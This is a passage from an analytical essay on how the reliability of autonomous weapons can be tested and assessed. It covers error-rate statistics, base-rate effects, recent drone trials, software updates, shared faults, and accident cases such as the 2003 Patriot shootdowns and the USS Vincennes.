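**Learning during use.** If a model learns its target profile in a laboratory and is then fixed, the munition in flight runs the same software that was tested. A model that keeps learning in flight may no longer match the tested version. Suppose that the munitions shared their results and treated every vehicle they hit as an example of a target. On average, more than half of the new examples would be wrong, and an early strike on a crane might make the remaining munitions more likely to attack cranes.

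In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to the CCW's member states, Wallach (2016) calls it "foolhardy" to deploy systems that can alter their own algorithms. He considers it impossible to retest a system that constantly learns. Wood excludes such systems from his own argument, but he cites McFarland and Assaad, who think that learning during use calls for a far stricter review without making a weapon inherently unpredictable or illegal.

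Their view is plausible if the learning has firm limits. If the software may adjust its heat threshold by at most 5% to suit the weather, testers can try both ends of the range. It is hard to see what they could try if the software may change the whole profile.

The example weapon does not learn in flight, but its manufacturer may still change the software between missions. Wallach warns that any correction or new feature can alter a system's behaviour in ways that only further testing will reveal, and he thinks no military can afford to fully test systems that are constantly upgraded. Wood and Rebera add that developers who retrain a model every few weeks or months may replace it before its review is finished. The assessor should therefore check that the munitions run the software version described in the test report.

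### How much unpredictability is acceptable?

According to Wallach, nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable. He sees predictability as a matter of degree that could, in theory, be expressed as a probability. Because risk depends on consequences as well as probability, he concludes that the risk of an autonomous weapon rises with the power of its munitions. For example, a machine gun does much less immediate damage than a ballistic missile.

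People should therefore accept less unpredictability in more destructive weapons. Taddeo and colleagues say this most directly, writing that the acceptable threshold of risk is lower when the decisions an AI system supports have a higher impact.

Suppose a government will accept an average of 0.1 civilian deaths per strike. If a wrong strike kills two people, up to 5% of strikes can be wrong. If the warhead is larger and a wrong strike kills 200, the limit falls to 0.05%. The example weapon would exceed even the 5% limit, because more than half of its strikes are wrong.

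This calculation needs a probability, but nobody can estimate one for the most troubling failures, such as the munitions attacking cranes when no one has thought of cranes. Wallach calls such cases "black swans", meaning unlikely, high-impact events that people do not even recognise as possible. A government can still limit the consequences by restricting what the weapon carries. Wallach therefore wants states to prohibit autonomous ballistic missiles, as well as autonomous submarines that can launch nuclear warheads, however well they perform in tests. He also recommends a broad prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons, with perhaps a few exceptions. His argument about destructive power supports this less strongly, since it also implies that a fair amount of unpredictability can be tolerable if the warhead is small enough.

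Taddeo and colleagues propose a more flexible standard, adapted from the safety principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Under a fixed limit, a commander can stop reducing the risk once it is low enough. Under this principle, a commander who could halve the search area without much harm to the mission would have to do so, even if the risk were already below such a limit. Taddeo and colleagues admit that the principle would not be enough by itself, and it depends on people noticing the risk.

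### Does lawful use require an explanation?

Wood writes that the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both treat explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI. Some writers consider it legally necessary. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* argues that commanders cannot exercise the "reasonable judgment" that humanitarian law requires if nobody can reconstruct why a system selected a target.

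This argument gets the timing wrong for weapons like the example, because the commander makes the legal judgement before launch, when there is no selection to explain. Wood adds that an explanation produced in flight has no value during the mission if no one is there to read it. A general explanation written in advance would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light that might affect the result, so it would either be too long to use or leave out things that matter. In his view, users of simple weapons such as anti-radar missiles only need to know when the weapons will and will not work.

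In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks whether good test results are enough if a system may be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons. If every training image of an air-defence vehicle shows it in the desert with deep tracks in the sand behind it, the software may learn to look for the tracks. It may then perform very well on a desert test range, but in farmland it may ignore a missile launcher on a road and attack a tractor in a muddy field.

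An explanation of how the software recognised its targets could have exposed this mistake before anyone used the weapon. Wood would not object, because he thinks explanations help the engineers who design and repair a system, but he claims they do much less for the people who deploy it. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether engineers and testers must have an explanation before a state may use the weapon.

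One reason not to insist on an explanation is that the available ones are often poor. Marijan's *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2025) describes a method in which engineers build a second, simpler model, such as a short decision tree, to imitate the outputs of the opaque one. The simple model is easy to read but only approximates the opaque one, and some scholars say that such methods offer an "ersatz understanding". Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heat maps show the parts of a picture of a dog that mattered to an image classifier. The maps look almost the same, although one gives the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other gives the evidence that it is a transverse flute.

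Testing also has limits. Boothby wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that can make a system fail, from biased data to enemy hacking, and to test for all of them. If Holland Michel is right that some failures are impossible to anticipate, no such list can exist. Boothby also points out that investigators can usually find out why a person made a mistake and learn from it, but may not be able to do this promptly, or at all, with an AI system.

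The law does not clearly settle whether an unexplainable process can count as discriminating. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on attacks, prohibits indiscriminate attacks but does not mention explanations, and Boothby leaves the question open. He expects states to demand more trustworthiness where mistakes would be worse. He suggests that a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten on a scale of zero to ten.

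The case for relying on test results is strongest when the tests closely match the conditions of use. If the testers have flown the munitions over the same kind of desert with the same kinds of traffic, an explanation of how the munitions work would add little that the commander needs to know. Over a kind of town that was never included in the tests, the results are much weaker evidence of how the munitions will behave, and a good explanation is one of the few things that could justify relying on them. Without one, the state has to test the munitions in a wider range of conditions or restrict their use.

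Wood and Rebera hope that soldiers with good practical judgement can make up for some of what nobody understands about a system. This may work when something looks odd. But Wood and Rebera require users to know at least the basics of how the system works, and even an excellent officer is unlikely to guess that the software is detecting tracks in the sand.

Two other works on the law also favour narrower use. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the duty to spare civilians restricts when and where armies may use autonomous weapons but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* treats findings about reliability as guides to use in a particular context.

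Such limits work only if the person who launches the weapon knows about them. Boothby thinks commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful, subject to any restrictions in the accompanying documents. The documents for the example weapon should therefore tell the commander that nobody has tested it against cranes.

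## Measuring error rates by testing

The example weapon's false acceptance rate of 0.5% has so far been an assumption. To estimate it, testers have to present the sensor with vehicles it should ignore and count how many it accepts. A weapon that wrongly accepts only one in 200 of these vehicles can still make more than half of its strikes in error, and its manufacturer has an incentive to advertise the first figure.

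A hit rate is the share of attempts in which the weapon hits the target that the testers set for it. It differs from an error rate because a munition could hit every such target and still attack things it should not, such as buses.

### From simulation to service

Testers often start with simulation because it is cheap and safe. A computer can generate thousands of launchers and lorries at different angles and temperatures for the weapon's software to classify. This can reveal faults in the software and show which situations deserve a field trial. But a simulation contains only what its programmers put into it. If they left out cranes, the test cannot show whether the software mistakes cranes for launchers.

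Range trials use real sensors and vehicles, and most don't require an explosion. Testers can carry the sensor under an aircraft, fly it past vehicles and record which ones it would have attacked. The US military did this with the Small Diameter Bomb II (SDB II), a glide bomb. *Three Successful Tests Move Raytheon’s SDB II Toward Production*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports the manufacturer's claim that the bomb's seeker can determine whether a vehicle has wheels or tracks. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported more than 2,260 target runs in varied terrain and weather. The seeker operated for 483 hours without an equipment failure, though it may still have misclassified some vehicles.

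In operational trials, military units use the weapon in conditions as close as possible to those of a real mission. These trials can expose problems in planning, loading and release that a sensor test would not. The operational test of the SDB II began in June 2018, and DOT&E recorded 31 releases in the following months. In the normal attack mode, six of 21 bombs missed, a hit rate of 71%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 89%.

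Once a weapon is in service, its users can monitor its performance in real conditions, but they often don't know what it hit. Testers on a range know what every vehicle is, whereas investigators may be unable to inspect a wreck behind enemy lines. If the munitions wrongly ignore a launcher, there is no wreck to inspect. If investigators can identify only one wrong strike in five, they will count one wrong strike per mission for the example weapon instead of five.

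### How many error-free trials are enough?

Suppose the sensor scans n vehicles that it should ignore and accepts none of them. Its false acceptance rate may still be above zero, because it may have ignored them all by chance. If the true rate is p, the sensor has a 1 − p chance of correctly ignoring each vehicle. If the trials are independent, the chance of ignoring all n is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Testers can choose a rate that they want to rule out and calculate how many trials would make such luck improbable. The usual limit is 5%:

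(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05)

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 0.5%, the testers need 598 trials without an error. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, they need 29,956. Dividing three by the rate gives a good estimate of the number of trials.

Testers would say that 598 error-free trials support an error rate below 0.5% "with 95% confidence". This means that a weapon with an error rate of 0.5% or worse would have at most a 5% chance of completing all 598 trials without an error. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the weapon's error rate is below 0.5%, because that chance also depends on what was known about the weapon before the trials.

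Even a weapon with a true error rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the 0.5% limit, has about a 45% chance of failing the test by making at least one error in 598 trials. Testers can allow one error, but they then need 947 trials for the same 95% confidence. They have to decide how many errors to allow before testing starts, because a manufacturer who restarts the count after every error will eventually get 598 error-free trials in a row from almost any weapon.

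The formula also assumes that the test vehicles resemble a random sample of those in the search area. Scanning one parked lorry 598 times is closer to one trial than to 598 independent trials. A weapon that wrongly accepts half of all fire engines as targets, but no other vehicles, would pass if the test included no fire engines. Random sampling also cannot represent an enemy who tries to fool the sensor.

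### Why most strikes can be wrong

Even an accurate estimate of the false acceptance rate does not directly give the share of strikes that will be wrong. In the example, the sensor accepts on average 4.5 air-defence vehicles and five others, so the share of wrong strikes is 5 / (4.5 + 5), or about 53%.

The sensor accepts only 0.5% of ordinary vehicles. But because there are 200 ordinary vehicles for every air-defence vehicle, 53% of the vehicles it accepts are ordinary, and this is the figure the commander needs to know. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem, and it also affects medical tests for rare diseases.

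Tests on a range can easily overstate how often a sensor will be right in the search area. If testers line up 100 launchers and 100 lorries, the sensor will accept, on average, 90 launchers and half a lorry, so more than 99% of the objects it accepts will be launchers. In the search area, where lorries far outnumber launchers, the same error rates mean that only 47% of the objects it accepts will be launchers.

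Better detection of real targets would hardly reduce the share of strikes that are wrong. Even if the sensor accepted all five air-defence vehicles, half of the strikes would still be wrong. Reducing that share substantially requires a lower false acceptance rate, and the number of trials needed to demonstrate a lower rate rises quickly as the rate falls.

| False acceptance rate | Wrong strikes expected per mission | Share of strikes that are wrong | Error-free trials needed to support a lower rate |
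|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 53% | 598 |
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 10% | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 2% | 29,956 |

Even if the sensor makes no mistakes in 598 trials, a commander cannot rule out, at the usual level of confidence, that about half of the weapon's strikes in this area would be wrong.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

The recent trials with published results were much smaller, and most of them measured hits or breakdowns rather than wrong targets.

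Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* describes one of the clearest test designs, a Ukrainian trial in September 2026 in which seven companies tested drones with automatic guidance. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the defence ministry recommended their products for procurement.

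Using the same scenario for everyone makes the comparison fair, but three attempts are very few. A drone that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing. Even three hits out of three would support only a hit rate above 37%. The pass mark also included no measure of how often the drones would lock onto the wrong vehicle.

According to DroneXL (2026), the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Virtus, a loitering munition made by the German company Stark, had missed in all four of its attempts in trials with British and German forces. The Jerusalem Post relayed that two of the misses were in Kenya, where one aircraft had a battery malfunction and caught fire on impact. By December, Germany's most senior officer, Carsten Breuer, was citing hit probabilities above 90%.

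If Virtus's hit rate had been 90% in the autumn, the chance of four misses in a row would have been one in 10,000. So either the weapon or the trial conditions must have changed a great deal. The number of launches also matters for the later claim. Ten hits out of ten would support a rate above 74%, but it takes 29 out of 29 to support one above 90%.

Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials* quotes Stark's defence that progress comes from "testing often, learning quickly". This is a reasonable approach to development, since engineers can learn from failed trials. But if the engineers changed the munition after the failures, only the later launches are evidence about the new version, which leaves a smaller sample.

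American drones also struggled in June 2025, when the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit spent four days in Alaska testing whether two long-range attack drones could find and hit targets while their signals were jammed. *Jammed and confused* (Military Times, 2025) reports that a drone from the company AV repeatedly failed to find its target and crashed into a hill, while one from Dragoon flew past its target, crashed and burned. Both drones came closer to their targets by the end. The project's leader, Trent Emeneker, said it was too early to tell how far jamming or software bugs were to blame. Testers cannot separate these causes by counting misses without data from inside the drone.

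A successful demonstration is just as hard to interpret. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a Swedish test in January 2026. A drone found several objects on a snowy range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene. The test showed that the system could do this, but one success in one attempt shows only that the success rate is above 5%, at 95% confidence.

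The Reuters journalist David Jeans reported that in April 2025 a US Navy procurement office announced a successful demonstration of the software that controls drone boats made by BlackSea. But in a test off California that July, one drone boat stalled and another drove into it and vaulted over its deck. The boats were made by two rival companies, BlackSea and Saronic. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A source told Jeans that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software.

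Defence Blog's *US Navy tests drone boat swarm* reports another success announced by the same office, with eight prototype boats. The boats shared software, weather and a plan, so the exercise should not be counted as eight independent trials. In May 2025, more than a dozen boats running software from the company Anduril stopped automatically after failing to follow instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. It would also be misleading to treat those stops as a dozen independent failures.

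People who intervene during a trial can also make a system look more reliable than it is. During a 2023 exercise with large drone ships, safety staff on board disabled the ships 13 times, according to a Navy official quoted in Defense Daily's *Navy Unmanned Official Optimistic On USV Testing and Improvements To Fix Autonomy*. These interventions did not all have the same cause, but testers who want to know how such ships would behave without a crew have to count every one, including any that prevented an accident.

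Small samples are common in weapons testing generally. The AARGM-ER, an American anti-radar missile, succeeded in one of three tests against simulated air defences in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FlightGlobal. That result is compatible with a true success rate of 1% or of 90%.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which covers military systems of all kinds, rated the testing as adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations. DOT&E had enough evidence to judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems and found four of them effective, or 36%, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. With only 11 systems, the decline could easily be due to chance. The Army had planned to demonstrate considerable autonomy in Air Launched Effects, small drones that aircraft launch to find threats or act as decoys, but cancelled the demonstration because the technology was immature.

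### When the conditions change

An error rate is an average over the test conditions. Suppose the example sensor wrongly accepts 0.2% of ordinary vehicles on dry ground and 1.7% in snow, because snow hides the outlines of their wheels. If four-fifths of the trials are on dry ground and the rest in snow, the test report will correctly give an overall rate of 0.5%. But in midwinter, when snow covers the ground, the sensor will accept about 17 ordinary vehicles instead of the five expected from the overall rate, and nine or ten of the 12 munitions will hit the wrong vehicle.

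Testing each set of conditions separately would avoid this mistake, but it takes many more trials. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day and night make 24 combinations, which at 598 trials each require 14,352 trials. DOT&E recommends designed experiments, in which testers vary several conditions at once and use statistics to separate the effects. This needs far fewer trials, but it can miss a failure that appears only in a rare combination, such as a drilling lorry and jamming together.

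Enemy behaviour can also change the share of wrong strikes without affecting the false acceptance rate. If the enemy parks its launchers under trees and the sensor then accepts only 45% of them, the expected number of correct strikes falls from 4.5 to 2.25, and the share of wrong strikes rises from 53% to 69%. If all five launchers leave before the munitions arrive, every strike will be wrong.

Heat and wind can stop a system from working before it identifies anything. Minval Politika's *Стало известно о провале армии США в тестировании военных технологий с ИИ* relays a Wall Street Journal account of a US Army exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. At about 43°C, servers overheated and batteries drained. Soldiers cooled their antennas with wet T-shirts, and strong winds carried drones behind ridges, where they lost contact. The exercise shows why testers should include the climate where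 a weapon will be used, but it is not evidence about how autonomous weapons choose targets, because these drones were not fully autonomous. DOT&E often approves test plans only conditionally, and it commonly complains that they neglect arctic and tropical environments.

Even a change of aircraft can make earlier test results unreliable. The SDB II hit in 71% of its normal attacks in the first operational test, and the Navy then tried it on the F/A-18E/F fighter. All four missions in the 2021 fiscal year were unsuccessful, according to DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II*. If the 71% rate had still applied, the chance of four failures in a row would have been less than 1%. DOT&E later described a hardware problem that affected the bomb's release from this aircraft, so the missions may have failed even though the seeker was as good as before.

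Training a sensor on varied images can help it work better in new places. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that the US Army trains its target-recognition software on images from a range of environments so that it can find camouflaged targets. The Army has tried the software with an operational unit and plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Good results there would be weak evidence of how well the software works in a forest in winter, even if the training images included many forests.

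### When the software changes

An update raises the same problem, because the 598 clean trials were run on the old version. If the software learned its target profile from images, retraining it on cranes can also change how it classifies buses, even if the engineers meant to change only how it handles cranes. With a new version every month, repeating the full test would take 7,176 trials a year.

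Testers can save most of this work by recording what the sensor measures. If they have recordings of 30,000 ordinary vehicles, a computer can run the new software on all of them and list every vehicle that the old and new versions classify differently, so people only need to examine those. This is a good way to catch new mistakes on familiar vehicles. But if engineers keep adjusting the software until it does well on the same recordings, the measured error rate will be too low, so testers need a supply of recordings that the engineers have not seen.

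Recordings also cannot be used to test every update. If an update makes the munition fly lower or turn earlier, its sensor will view vehicles from angles the recordings do not include, so testers have to fly it again. In 2024, a test of the SDB II revealed an anomaly in its targeting software. DOT&E expected the programme to fix the software and then verify the fix in flight tests with the F-35.

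Too much retesting can also delay improvements. Chris Bonzagni, a former Pentagon official who helped set up a programme for vetting small drones, told Military Times that making companies prove compliance after every upgrade had held back innovation. He was talking about rules on suppliers, mainly a ban on key Chinese components, rather than error rates. But the concern applies to weapons tests too, since a slow process can leave soldiers with an older and worse version.

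A sensible compromise is to match the retest to the change. A new map display might need only a brief check, but a retrained target profile should have to pass the false-acceptance test again. The officials who approve the weapon also need to know which version the testers used. In 2025, DOT&E found some testing inadequate partly because the tested systems did not represent the ones in the field.

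### Can simulation and staged fielding close the gap?

Simulation is most useful where live testing is impossible. DOT&E says that range safety, security, cost and logistics all limit live trials. The Pentagon built the Joint Simulation Environment for the F-35 fighter, and DOT&E credits it with realistic scenarios that contain more threats than testers could have staged in the open air. A simulator could likewise test the example weapon's software on 30,000 simulated vehicles in an afternoon.

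But those 30,000 trials would measure the error rate in the simulated world. Running more of them would make that estimate more precise, but would not correct for differences between the simulation and the real world. Testers therefore have to compare the simulator's predictions with live results. If the simulator predicts a false acceptance rate of 0.5%, they should expect about one error in 200 live trials. If they see five, the simulator is probably wrong, because if the predicted rate were correct, five or more errors would occur less than once in 200 such tests.

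*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for catching space debris, with 20 formal requirements that researchers checked both in simulation and on physical equipment. Some requirements that appeared to hold in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware. Checking a simulator properly also costs money. In the 2025 fiscal year, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one wider test strategy because neither had the resources for it.

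Staged fielding means using a weapon first in a few easy situations and expanding its use as evidence accumulates. The Navy made limited early operational use of the SDB II on the F/A-18E/F in 2025, before declaring it operational on that aircraft (NAVAIR, *Navy declares initial operational capability for SDB II on Super Hornet*, 2026). The Pentagon now wants to rely more on such experience. The officials leading Project Agincourt, its effort to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, wrote in a letter quoted by MeriTalk that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems it expands and which it cuts.

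Combat is a poor place to measure false acceptances, even though no test range can fully imitate a war and a weapon that works only in theory is useless. Commanders notice whether the enemy's launchers have stopped firing, but they may never learn that a munition also destroyed a lorry 20 kilometres away. Choosing the best performer from a large group after a few attempts also rewards luck.

Staged fielding is also slow. If the example weapon starts in a desert with 20 ordinary vehicles per mission, its sensor will need 30 missions to scan 598 of them, and any mistakes will be strikes on real people. Even a perfect record would support using the weapon only in similar deserts.

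A safer method would be to put the sensor and its software on a reconnaissance drone with no warhead. One flight over the actual search area would expose the sensor to about 1,000 ordinary vehicles. To count its false acceptances, analysts would have to identify only the nine or ten vehicles it accepted. They could repeat this after every update or change of season. In the example, though, the drone would have to fly over the air-defence vehicles that the munitions are supposed to destroy.

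## Estimating how far an accident could spread

Two weapons with the same error rate can make very different numbers of mistakes before someone stops them. If a crew fires a homing missile and sees it hit the wrong radar, they can hold back the next one. A drone with the same fault and 12 missiles could destroy 12 wrong radars before anyone learns about the first.

In *Unintentional risks*, a presentation at a UNIDIR event in Geneva, Borrie (2016) asked whether anyone had systematically mapped the risks from autonomous weapons that behave in ways their designers and operators did not intend. Testing can help analysts estimate how likely such behaviour is. To estimate the consequences, they also need to know how long a failure would last and how many weapons it would affect.

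### Harm before anyone can intervene

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm that a failing system could do before a person corrects it. It depends on the warhead, the surroundings, the area the weapon can reach, the speed of its attacks, its ammunition and the time until someone intervenes. The last three limit the number of wrong strikes, which cannot exceed the smaller of these two figures:

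munitions available

strikes per minute × minutes until someone intervenes

Suppose a software fault makes the example weapon's munitions attack the first vehicle they meet. If the crew launches one munition every ten minutes and discovers the fault after half an hour, just before the fourth launch, the munitions will have hit three vehicles. If the crew launches all 12 together, they may hit 12 vehicles before anyone notices the fault. Staggering the launches therefore prevents three-quarters of the harm, although the fault is just as likely to occur. Staggering works only if the crew can see what the first munitions hit, and it gives the enemy more time to react.

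Scharre's four ways of attacking a radar differ in how far an accident could spread. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so a faulty one has little time to find a wrong target. Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. A faulty Harpy can hit only one wrong target, but the crew may be unable to recall others already in the air. A fully autonomous drone might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

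A failing weapon can also cause trouble without firing. Scharre credits Borrie with observing that an armed machine that did not respond to commands would obstruct its own side, much like a minefield laid by accident.

### Twelve separate faults or one shared fault

Suppose each of the 12 munitions has a 1% chance of failing in this way. If the faults are independent, such as a loose wire in one munition, the chance that all 12 fail is 0.01¹², or 10⁻²⁴, which is small enough to ignore. But if the 1% is the chance of a single software fault that affects every copy, the chance that all 12 fail is also 1%.

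| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per mission | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 11.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all 12 fail | 10⁻²⁴ | 1% |

The average is the same in both cases, so reporting only the average would hide the difference. The shared fault affects fewer missions, but when it does, all the munitions fail at once.

Most weapons could have both independent and shared faults. If only a tenth of each munition's 1% chance of failure comes from shared software, the chance that all 12 fail is about 0.1%, which is 10²¹ times higher than with independent faults alone. An analyst estimating the worst case should therefore look first for anything the munitions have in common, including their software, maps, satellite signals and batteries.

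Scharre describes a real fault shared by F-22 fighters. On the fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, the computers of eight F-22s shut down as the aircraft crossed the international date line. The testers knew about the date line but had not discovered how the software would respond to it, and testing a ninth F-22 at the same base would not have shown them.

Such faults are hard to eliminate from large programs. Scharre cites an estimate that rigorous testing can reduce coding errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines. At that rate, the F-35's 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but every aircraft running the same software would contain the same errors.

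One possible defence is to use two versions of the software, written by different teams. If six munitions run each version, and each version has an independent 1% chance of a fault, the chance that all 12 fail drops from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance that at least six fail rises from 1% to about 2%. The faults may not be independent, because teams that train their software on the same images may produce the same mistakes.

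Scharre thinks people are less prone to this problem because, although they make mistakes too, thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. This is probably true of most mistakes, but soldiers who have the same training and look at the same kind of screen are less independent than he suggests.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of accidents in complex systems after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. As Scharre recounts, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light also failed. All this happened within 13 seconds.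 The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes.

Perrow attributed such accidents to two properties of a system. The first is complex interactions, where parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. The leaky seal, for instance, had no obvious connection with the pumps. The second is tight coupling, where the parts have no slack between them, so a failure in one spreads before anyone can react. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

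Adding safeguards does not necessarily solve the problem. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), which draws on Perrow and cites Borrie's earlier work, warns that backups can themselves cause accidents. Backups add parts that can interact, make the system harder to understand and may encourage operators to take more risks.

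Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons. A weapon that goes straight from detecting a target to attacking it is tightly coupled, and requiring human approval adds some slack. He compares the person who approves attacks to a circuit breaker, because pausing before each one gives that person a chance to stop one error from becoming many. UNIDIR doubts that human-machine teams would be enough, since people cannot correct a machine in time if they do not understand what it is doing. It also expects machine learning to make hidden interactions more likely.

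The claim that accidents are inevitable is weaker than it sounds because it does not specify how soon one is likely. If each mission has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident, an accident becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 missions. An army that flies ten missions a year would take nearly seven centuries to reach that number, but one that flies 10,000 a year would take about eight months. Perrow's theory helps to identify which systems are dangerous and why, but it does not give their accident rate.

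In Perrow's terms, the example weapon is tightly coupled, because nobody approves its attacks or can stop them once a munition finds a match. Its interactions are fairly simple, though, because the munitions do not communicate. If they shared targets by radio, one false detection could send all 12 to the same bus.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose radar and computer track and classify objects in the sky and guide missiles towards them. The United States and its allies deployed about 60 Patriot units for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, the units' task was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

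In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

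The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF system had a fault that its crew did not know about, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. A second, unencrypted IFF code could have identified the aircraft, but nobody had loaded the codes into the Patriot. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The board also criticised the rules of engagement, the planning of aircraft routes and the instructions for flying without IFF.

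The last of the eight factors was that training and firing doctrine had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so a little more of what Perrow calls slack might have prevented the accident.

The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, using the word to mean that the battery was largely cut off from its headquarters. The crew approved the shot, so the Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon.

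Scharre describes the computer's classification, the IFF system and the human operator as three independent safeguards that all failed. The inquiry suggests that they were closely linked. The computer treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the crew then trusted the computer. Because communications equipment was missing, the crew lacked information about nearby aircraft and may have found it harder to receive the second set of IFF codes. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 times would all fail together once in a million times, but if one failure usually causes the other two, the figure is closer to one in 100.

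On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Accounts of the cause differ. According to Scharre, the Patriot falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. Since the loss of the Tornado, the Army had kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. An operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for the supposed missile, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired at once. Each interceptor carries its own radar, as MIT Technology Review explains, and this one may have found the F/A-18 nearby.

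According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, found instead that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. If this is right, people in three places made the same mistake, which counts against relying on differences between human operators as a safeguard. The Defense Science Board warns that there is often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents, and its full report is classified.

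The number of friendly aircraft also mattered. The Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during the invasion, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that the possible encounters between Patriots and friendly aircraft ran into the millions. If there were two million encounters, a one in a million chance of a shootdown in each would produce two shootdowns on average. The error rate per encounter may therefore have been tiny, even though two of the Patriots' 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The same base-rate problem makes most of the example weapon's strikes wrong.

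Scharre argues that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more aircraft, because nobody would have been there to stop it. This is plausible for the Tornado, since the same broad criteria could have matched the next aircraft with a faulty IFF system. It is less convincing for the F/A-18, because Scharre himself thinks the combination of events behind that accident was unlikely to recur. People did intervene after the first accident, but the second still happened ten days later.

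### The Vincennes and the South African gun

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. Seven minutes later, the cruiser shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. The US Navy's inquiry attributed the error to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. Critics have also blamed the ship's displays, which made it hard to see whether an aircraft was climbing.

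The captain authorised the shot, so the weapon did not choose its own target. A machine that used the recorded altitude correctly might have spared the airliner, which supports the view that automation is sometimes safer than human judgement. But someone would still have had to write a rule for aircraft that approach a warship during a battle and do not answer radio warnings. The case also shows that the number of wrong strikes is not enough to judge the scale of an accident.

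On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired uncontrollably during a South African army exercise at Lohatlha, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than a dozen. The defence ministry's inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Early press reports had suggested a computer fault, and people have cited the accident as an example of an out-of-control robot.

The accident is therefore poor evidence about software or the choice of targets, but better evidence of how little time a supervisor may have. A twin-barrelled gun of this type fires about 18 rounds a second, so if a supervisor took two seconds to reach the off switch, the gun would already have fired about 36 rounds.

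### When automated systems meet

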